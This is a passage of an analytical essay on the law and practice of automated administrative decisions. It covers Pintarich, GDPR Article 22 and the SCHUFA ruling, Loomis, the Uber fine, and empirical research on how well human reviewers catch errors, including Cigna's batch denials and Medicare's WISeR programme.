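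Kerr's dissent adds a distinction to Austin's account of acts that misfire. Nobody needs to obey a tax demand issued by a dog catcher. But a legally flawed decision by the right official, which lawyers call a purported decision, often keeps its practical effect until a court sets it aside. The tax office could have argued that the December letter was a purported decision, and that the error in it allowed the office to decide again. It argued instead that there had been no decision of any kind.

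Pintarich had to pay the office's legal costs and still owed most of the interest. At the hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to rely on contract or on estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has acted on. He did, but the court held that it was too late, because the office might have called different evidence had he raised these claims at the start. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October (The Tax Institute, 2018). Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports the tax office's position that it had considered his requests three times and found each time that full remission was not warranted.

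Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, argues that the case was a missed opportunity to update the legal idea of a decision. She reports that a senator asked the tax commissioners how they would assure the public that it could rely on the office's letters. One commissioner agreed that the letter reflected badly on the office and promised steps to make automated letters reliable.

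The majority's rule can also work against the government. If a decision requires a mental process, a system that stops benefits without an official considering the claims makes no decisions, unless a statute provides otherwise. This might help a claimant who wants her payments back, but it might also leave her with nothing to appeal against. Kerr's test is better for the people affected. Someone who relied on a mistake in their favour could hold the agency to it, at least until the agency corrected it through a proper procedure, and someone refused by mistake would have a decision to challenge.

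### Statutes that supply a decision-maker

Legislators can make a computer's output count as a decision in law. Under section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998*, an official or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" may make a benefit decision. The section covers many benefits, including jobseekers' payments and the state pension. The officer must answer for how the computer runs but does not have to consider individual claims.

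Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal legislation, advises departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system can make an administrative decision under an Act only with express legal authority. It also advises that the Act must give ultimate responsibility to a human, identified by position or title. Drafters typically do this by providing that the system's decision "is taken to be made by" that person, usually a minister or agency head.

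Everyone involved knows that the secretary has not seen the file. The fiction that she made the decision is useful because it gives the declaration an author who holds the right position. In Searle's formula, the system's entry "not entitled" counts as the secretary's decision in the context of that Act. If the program has wrongly counted two paydays as one month's earnings, the resulting false finding is also hers.

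A clause like this might not have helped Pintarich either. The *National Health Act 1953*, for example, allows a minister to arrange for computer programs to take administrative action under part of the Act. A court would ask whether the minister had arranged for this program to take this kind of action. Nobody at the tax office had arranged for a letter template to decide requests about interest, so the office could still have said the template's output was an accident.

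These clauses have become common in Australia. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 legislative provisions across 11 federal agencies. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, report 46 by 2024 and complain that Parliament added the clauses one at a time, many with no safeguards.

Most of the dispute is about which decisions a program should be able to take. Brennan and colleagues imagine a benefit that goes to anyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. The answer is the same whether a clerk or a program looks up the name. But deciding whether someone is a "fit and proper person", or has made "reasonable efforts", requires judgement. The OPC warns that a program may apply fixed criteria where the law requires someone to consider each case on its merits. It tells departments to get advice from the Attorney-General's Department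 before asking for a clause that would automate such judgements.

In 2026 the Australian government proposed to go further in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. According to Brennan and colleagues, the bill as introduced would have let the scheme's chief executive use programs even for actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. They knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. The proposal also responds directly to the Pintarich majority, because many statutory powers, including the power to cancel tax interest, depend on an official being "satisfied" of something, and the bill would have let a program meet such a requirement in the NDIS. Brennan and colleagues recommended that the law generally forbid this, except where the discretion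 is clearly used for the affected person's benefit.

The Australian Government's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), issued in July, still provided for automated decisions in the NDIS, with "protections and requirements" on how to automate them. None of the later changes listed in the government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026), and it received Royal Assent the next day.

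Australia still has no general law on when agencies may automate decisions, although the royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government consider one. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, an independent proposal, followed in September.

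### Can a machine have the authority to decide?

A critic could say that a statute naming a computer as decision-maker should not be read literally. One argument relies on Austin's conditions, which include an accepted procedure and the right person to carry it out. A language model can write a flawless judgment, but it holds no office and nobody has agreed to be bound by its words. On this view, its output only imitates a ruling, so AI may help with drafting, but an authorised human must perform every binding act.

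That is correct for a model that nobody has appointed, which is like a spectator shouting "Out!" from the stands. But it doesn't show that an institution couldn't make a system's output binding. An umpire's authority over batsmen comes from the rules of the game, and the rules could give the same authority to a camera. Institutions also give statuses to things without minds, such as banknotes and boundary stones. The argument may still support a rule that only humans should make binding decisions, but that is a recommendation about how to design institutions and needs its own justification.

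Appointing the machine would not remove a difficulty that Butlin and Viebahn (2025) raise in *AI assertion*. They argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The second condition follows from their view of assertion as a social practice governed by norms. Language models with only their initial training on large amounts of text fail the first condition. Models that developers have trained further to be correct may satisfy it but still fail the second.

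Butlin and Viebahn write about assertion rather than declaration, but a grade or an eligibility finding is both. If a marking model can't make assertions, it is unclear who asserts that a script earned 38 marks. They also discuss proxy assertions, which AI systems can generate on behalf of the people using them. An exam board that publishes a model's mark would then itself be asserting that mark, much as a company makes assertions through a press release, and candidates and regulators can sanction the board. The Australian practice of naming a responsible official has a similar effect in law.

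A third argument concerns intention. Many legal theorists hold that a legal text must express what some authority intended. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, accept that language models produce legal texts without intending anything, and conclude that theorists must give up this requirement. In their view, law can be created without intention, and people can still interpret the text to find out what it requires.

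One example is an ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil. After the 35-member council adopted it, a councillor revealed in November 2023 that ChatGPT had written the whole text from a 49-word prompt. This is good evidence that a text's origin doesn't affect its validity. It is weaker evidence that law needs no intention, because the councillors intended to pass the ordinance when they voted for it. A benefits system that issues thousands of refusals overnight is a harder test, since nobody votes on the refusals. Even then, people intended to set up the system and treat its outputs as decisions, and that general intention may be enough.

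Authority therefore seems to come from the institution. But if a system's outputs bind the public because the institution has adopted them in advance, they should bind the institution too. The tax office did not dispute that the December letter recorded its decision about when Pintarich had to pay. It disowned only what the same letter said about interest, and Justice Kerr found this combination highly artificial.

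### The three conditions in Article 22

European data protection law addresses the danger that a machine settles someone's case while the organisation using it maintains that a human is in charge. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this concern to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assesses someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The current EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

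Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision about a person, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit or cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A platform would probably meet the third condition if it closed the account of someone who sells for a living, but probably not if it removed one holiday photo.

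Of the conditions in Article 22, "solely" is the easiest for organisations to try to avoid, since they could pay someone to click "approve" on every case. European data protection authorities therefore stated in guidelines adopted in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and more than a token. Article 22 tests whether the official's involvement made any real difference to the conclusion, whereas the court in *Pintarich* asked whether an official had reached a conclusion at all.

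If all three conditions hold, the decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as the health records used in automated diagnosis.

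Article 22 is worded as a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, which caused a dispute about whether people must invoke it. The authorities read it as a prohibition, which an organisation breaks as soon as it makes such a decision when no exception applies. If people had to invoke the right, an organisation could automate freely until someone objected, and many people never learn that a machine decided their case.

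### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

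The EU's Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that a credit agency's production of a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

The Court of Justice treated the score as the decision because it was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted, SCHUFA would not have had to give the applicant the information that Article 22 decisions require, although only SCHUFA knew how the score was produced. The bank might have had to give her that information, but would have been unable to.

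Whether a score is a decision therefore depends on what someone else does with it. SCHUFA could send the same score to two lenders. If one refuses nearly everybody below a cutoff and the other weighs it lightly against income and savings, the score is a decision for the first lender but only information for the second. SCHUFA therefore has to know how lenders use its scores. The court ruled on credit scores, but its reasoning could extend to a company that sells fraud scores to benefits offices, or essay marks to exam boards, if those institutions nearly always follow them.

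*SCHUFA* and *Pintarich* seem to contradict each other because the courts used the word "decision" for different purposes. In *Pintarich*, the Australian judges had to determine whether an official had used a legal power. They ruled that a tax official's letter was not a decision because he hadn't thought about the interest. Calling it a decision would have bound the tax office. In *SCHUFA*, the European judges had to determine when a set of protections begins. They ruled that a score was a decision even though no human had thought about it, which imposed duties on SCHUFA without giving it any power over the bank. An output can therefore be a decision in one of these senses but not the other.

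### When a human still signs

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a more formal approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending, which rated Loomis as high risk. The judge mentioned this rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation, and imposed a sentence that included six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the company would not disclose how the program weighed its inputs.

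The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Nor may a score be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and reports containing scores must carry written warnings about their limits. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this.

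The court in *SCHUFA* looked at what lenders usually did when they received a low score, while the court in *Loomis* relied on what one judge had put on record in one case. The *Loomis* approach, like that in *Pintarich*, depends on an official's own account of his thinking. It is easier to apply, but it protects poorly against undue influence, because a judge may sincerely believe that a score made no difference and be wrong. The cases are only partly comparable, because *Loomis* concerned a constitutional right and *SCHUFA* concerned the wording of a regulation. But if Wisconsin's judges had refused probation to almost everyone with a high score, a court applying the *SCHUFA* test would have had good reason to treat the score as the decision.

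AI can also shape a decision without recommending anything. The UK Home Office has developed one tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts and another that searches its policy information about applicants' home countries. A caseworker still decides whether to grant asylum. In an evaluation published in 2025, the department reported that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and it removed those summaries from the trial. PYMNTS's *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* (2026) reports that the department may face an investigation after the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, raised questions in its research about accuracy, transparency and safeguards.

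None of the tests discussed so far works well for summaries. Suppose an applicant describes two arrests and the summary mentions one. A caseworker who reads only the summary may conclude that a single arrest does not amount to persecution, and refuse the claim. She has gone through a mental process and reached her own conclusion, so the refusal is a decision by the *Pintarich* standard. The summary gave no score or recommendation, so it is hard to say that she "drew strongly" on one. Yet the omission may have determined the outcome, so whether she checked the transcript matters more here than whether a human decided.

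### The fine against Uber

The output of Uber's system for suspending drivers more clearly counted as a decision. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts automatically when it suspected fraud or when customers' reviews were too low. These deactivations were temporary, but drivers whose reviews stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

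The case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took complaints from 171 drivers to the national regulator. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them, and fined the company €824,990,000. The Board dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022, whereas Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, gives 2020 to 2022.

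The fine against Uber is the second largest under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion penalty against Meta in 2023. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. A spokesperson called the fine disproportionate. The company told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone.

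The authority faulted Uber for how it made the decisions, so it did not need to show that the drivers were innocent. Some suspensions followed suspicions that drivers had taken unnecessary detours to raise their fares, and some of those suspicions may have been correct.

### Different rules in Britain, California and Australia

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, these have allowed organisations to make significant decisions by automated means as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. The new articles define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which puts into statute what EU authorities had said in guidelines.

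A British company that isn't using sensitive data can now automate a significant decision with only the safeguards in place, while a company in the EU still needs one of the three exceptions. The difference may be small for an online lender, which can often argue that an automated credit check is necessary for the loan contract. It could be large for a company like Uber, which would find it harder to show that its contracts with drivers require automatic suspensions. In Britain, suspensions like those in the Dutch case might now be lawful under these articles if Uber informed the drivers and let them contest the decision before a human.

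California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses will have to notify people before using it, explain it on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human's decision, but the regulator removed this. A score that a loan officer weighs with other information is therefore likely to fall outside the rules, even if it strongly influences the decision. The rules also apply only to businesses, so a state benefits office has no duties under them.

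Australia uses a wider definition but requires only disclosure. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose certain uses of automation in their privacy policies. Corrs' *Automated decision-making* explains that this duty covers programs that make a decision and programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. It could therefore cover a program that produces a credit score or a case summary, even if a human makes the decision.

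| Rules | Does influential advice to a human count? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 22** | Yes, for a credit score on which the lender draws strongly | Unlawful without a contract, legal authority or explicit consent |
| **UK, Articles 22A to 22D** | Only if the human's involvement is not meaningful | Lawful with safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| **California, from January 2027** | Only if the technology substantially replaces the human's decision | Notice, explanation and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |
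| **Australia, from December 2026** | Yes, if it is substantially and directly related to the decision | Disclosure in a privacy policy |

The European Commission has tried to move the EU closer to the British position. In November 2025 it proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would remove one of the main arguments against companies that automate for convenience. The proposal had not replaced the existing rule by October 2026, when Rijo still described the original Article 22, with its three exceptions, as the law in force.

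## Does human approval make an automated decision sound?

Many institutions respond to the rules on automated decisions by having someone approve each output before it takes effect. This approval gives the output authority, because the person who signs holds the position that a declaration requires. It is also meant to catch errors, because that person may notice a false finding and refuse to sign.

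A benefits officer who clicks "approve" on a refusal without opening the file may have given it authority, but she has not checked whether it is correct. If the regulations let her decide such claims, her click makes the refusal the office's decision, whether or not the claimant's earnings were over the limit. Even that authority could be challenged, since a court following the majority in *Pintarich* might ask whether she had reached any conclusion about the claim.

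### What the rules require of a reviewer

The 2017 European guidelines on Article 22 rule out token review. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Uber has stated that its suspensions now include human review, but assessing that review requires examining what its reviewers can see and change.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that grade students, assess creditworthiness or help public authorities decide who gets benefits, but not ordinary content moderation. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26,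 the institution using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as grading and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Neither the guidelines nor the Act sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a reviewer could have all the required powers and training and still miss most errors.

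Ben Green made a broader version of this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that they relied on human reviewers who, on the evidence then available, struggled to tell good algorithmic advice from bad and often overrode it in the wrong cases. Green also argued that promising oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt a system. Most of his evidence predates today's language models, but few institutions have since shown this before adopting a system.

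### How review can add errors

Suppose a benefits office's system produces 10,000 findings, of which 500 are wrong, and officers review them all. They catch 20% of the wrong findings, which removes 100 errors, but they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, which adds 190. The office now makes 590 wrong decisions, 90 more than the system alone would have made. These figures are invented, but review can have this effect even when officers are neither lazy nor foolish. When correct findings greatly outnumber wrong ones, even a small rate of mistaken overrides can add more errors than review removes.

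Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

When 5% of outputs are wrong, reviewers have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If they overturn 2% of correct findings, they need to catch more than 38% of the wrong ones to do any good. The same reviewers become less useful as the system improves:

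| Wrong outputs out of 10,000 | Caught (20%) | Correct outputs overturned (2%) | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 400 | 160 | 1,760 |
| 500 | 100 | 190 | 590 |
| 100 | 20 | 198 | 278 |

The officers in the first example overturned 290 findings, or 2.9%. Officers in another office could have the same override rate but overturn 250 wrong findings and 40 correct ones, which would cut the errors from 500 to 290. A low rate doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, since a perfect reviewer of a system that is wrong 1% of the time would overturn only 1% of its outputs.

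### What reviewers do in experiments

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without the checking one would otherwise do, lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. Excessive distrust of the machine leads reviewers to overturn more correct outputs.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first of two studies, 192 online participants answered difficult two-option questions with help from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which got 75% of them right on its own. Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after talking to the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

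In the second study, participants checked the model's longer answers by researching them online, and one group also received guidance from the model on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong. An officer who looks something up may therefore become more confident in a wrong answer. The participants were not experts in the subjects, so the result applies more directly to a clerk checking a medical finding than to a doctor.

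Recchia and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. There was no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, while teams creating content tended to gain. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the table above, in which the same reviewers improve the results of a poor system and worsen those of a good one.

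Marking has received less attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. The researchers told them that university regulations required a human to check the marks. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with other approaches, such as focusing on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer where the AI tended to award points unjustly. The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors participants caught.

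According to Sterz and co-authors, whose account Faas and colleagues draw on, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can weaken, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Regulations can give someone the power to intervene, but the other three depend largely on working conditions.

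### Judges who disagree with the score

Courtroom evidence is the main challenge to the view that people simply defer to machines. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who receive risk scores, such as the COMPAS rating in *Loomis*, when deciding bail, sentences or parole. It concludes that the scores have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

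The best evidence comes from the first randomised trial of a risk-scoring tool in a working court, with a sample of 1,891. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, computes a score from nine factors. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the tool, and this held across gender and race.

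A later analysis compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges who hadn't seen them. The tool made more mistakes than the judges and was harsher in requiring cash bail. A court that let it decide alone would apparently have done worse, so it was useful that judges could disagree with it. Research in Virginia found that a sentencing tool's influence on judges declined over time. Laboratory studies also suggest that such tools can have limited influence. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

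Judges who often overrule an algorithm's score do not always improve decisions, and whether they should overrule it depends on the score. In Virginia, judges' departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias. A separate simulation of bail decisions estimated that if judges had followed a more advanced algorithm, crime could have fallen by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

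These findings are strong evidence against assuming that people always approve automated decisions without scrutiny, but they may not apply to an office that processes refusals in bulk. A judge has to hear the case whatever the score, sees the defendant, and treats the score as one consideration among several, whereas the benefits officer only has to accept or reject a completed refusal. Nearly all the research also comes from the United States, few of the studies are of high quality, and most of the tools use simple statistics rather than modern machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi expect that further research may revise their conclusions.

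### Caseworkers and recruiters

Human approval was close to a formality in Polish job centres. From 2014 they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a person's group, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. So few changes would be right only if the program was correct more than 99% of the time, which is hard to believe because it relied on a short questionnaire.

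Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more selective about which recommendations they followed. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made the system display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the families. This is unusually good field evidence because it shows that workers disproportionately overrode errors, which an override rate alone can't show.

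Recruiters in Denmark also seem to have improved on an algorithm's recommendations. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an algorithm recommends a list of candidates, which the recruiter can use or skip before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiters' own choices were fairer to men and women than the algorithm's list, and the results were fairest when recruiters looked at the list first and then searched for themselves.

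The recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so some of the difference may come from the vacancies. They also found candidates of their own, so they did more than approve a list. The study measured gender balance, not whether recruiters contacted the best candidates. One of the researchers works for Jobindex.

Better AI can lead people to put in less effort. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If this is common, the reviewers in the table would catch less than 20% of errors in the bottom row, where their mistaken overrides already do the most harm.

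### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known example of people signing automated decisions without reviewing them comes from the American health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes software called PxDx, which compared each test or procedure with a list of those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. The software set aside claims that didn't match, and a company doctor then signed the denials in batches. Under laws and regulations in many states, a doctor is supposed to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

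Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting fifty denials took about ten seconds. That is too little time to open a patient's file or compare it with a coverage policy.

Cigna disputed the account. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they happened after treatment. Patients could still have to pay the bill themselves. Patients in California sued in 2023 over the lack of individual review, so the case raises doubts about whether the signatures were enough even to authorize a denial.

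When doctors approve everything on the software's list, the decisions are as accurate as the list. The harm is that the patient, the regulator and perhaps the insurer itself believe a doctor has checked the claim, which can delay the discovery of a faulty rule that affects thousands of people.

### Who signs a denial in Medicare's WISeR programme

In January 2026 Medicare began using private companies and AI to review requests for certain treatments in six states. The programme, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers more than a dozen services on which the government thinks Medicare may be wasting money, such as steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, says the programme could affect roughly 6.4 million people.

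When the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced the programme, it said that licensed clinicians, "not machines", would make the final decision that a request does not meet the coverage rules (CMS, 2025). CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every denial, but does not require anyone to review approvals.

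This one-sided rule shifts the errors in patients' favour. Suppose a company's model recommends 3,000 denials, 300 of them wrong, and 7,000 approvals, 200 of them wrong. Clinicians with the same abilities as the benefits officers review only the denials. They reverse 60 of the wrong ones, leaving 240, and also reverse 54 of the correct ones, so wrong approvals rise from 200 to 254. Total errors fall only from 500 to 494, but 60 more patients get treatment that Medicare should cover. The rule can't create a wrongful denial, but it doesn't help the other 240 patients, whose wrongful denials the clinicians approved.

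How many errors the clinicians catch may depend partly on money. CMS pays each company a share of what Medicare saves, which Terzo reports can be as high as 20%. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the calculation for a request made before treatment starts from the average Medicare spending on the service in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's quality. The company earns this amount for a denial and nothing comparable for an approval.

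CMS has tried to offset the incentive. A company gets no payment for a denial that is overturned on resubmission or appeal, and may have to return any payment already received. It gets at most one payment per patient for each service, and has to cover the cost of processing repeated requests. CMS also audits the companies' decisions, and can cut the pay of those that are inaccurate or slow, or remove them from the programme. But if a doctor gives up after a wrongful denial, the company keeps its payment unless an audit finds the mistake.

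It is less clear whether the companies are making decisions at all. They call a denial before treatment a "non-affirmation". The doctor can then resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician. She can also go ahead with the treatment and bill Medicare. One of Medicare's regular contractors then decides on the claim, and only that decision is open to formal appeal. In principle, a non-affirmation is therefore close to a warning. But a hospital may be unwilling to operate without knowing that it will be paid, which in effect denies the patient the operation.

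The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice launching WISeR substantially affects the rights and obligations of patients and their doctors, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. CMS points out that Medicare's coverage criteria are unchanged. GAO and CMS can both be right, since the companies can decide claims using the same criteria.

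### What the WISeR records show

Much of what the public knows about WISeR in practice comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked CMS for records in January and sued in March (EFF, 2026). It published about 1,000 pages in September and over 800 more in October. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, written for EFF, Cohen (2026) says the first batch shows widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of harm to patients.

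Two of the companies denied 5,944 requests in three months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to Terzo. The number of denials is hard to interpret by itself, because the companies were right to deny any requests for treatments that Medicare doesn't cover. To find out whether the denials were correct, someone would have to compare the medical files from a sample of them with the coverage rules.

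Letters from CMS to four of the six companies show more of what went wrong. In February CMS told Genzeon, the company for New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three days. CMS also learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. In March CMS questioned Virtix Health, in Washington, about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance.

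Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and maintained that its technical problems had not affected clinical review. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. But in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Such a delay harms a patient in pain even if the procedure is eventually approved.

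Most of these failures concern paperwork and delay, and a rule about who signs a denial does little for a patient who never receives the denial letter. The letter about Virtix's denial patterns is the most relevant to the quality of the review itself. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, call for stronger legal limits on government use of automated decisions. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that EFF questions, among other things, whether the clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the AI. CMS could largely answer this by publishing how long clinicians spend on each file and how often they reject a denial that the software recommends.

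Congress may end the WISeR programme before anyone finds out. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had already approved a ban on funding it, but the ban stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

### What helps reviewers catch errors

Reviewers do better when they have information that the system lacks, but only if they can tell which parts of it matter. A risk tool uses only recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, while a judge may also learn about the circumstances of the offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a study of 62 bail judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely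 to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how someone will behave on bail.

Human approval may also help less in future. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They found that the participants had probably succeeded in part by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. As models learn more, there are fewer questions that only the person can answer. A benefits officer can still learn new facts by phoning the claimant, who may explain that one month had two paydays. The physicians in Utah's prescription pilot lacked this advantage because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered.

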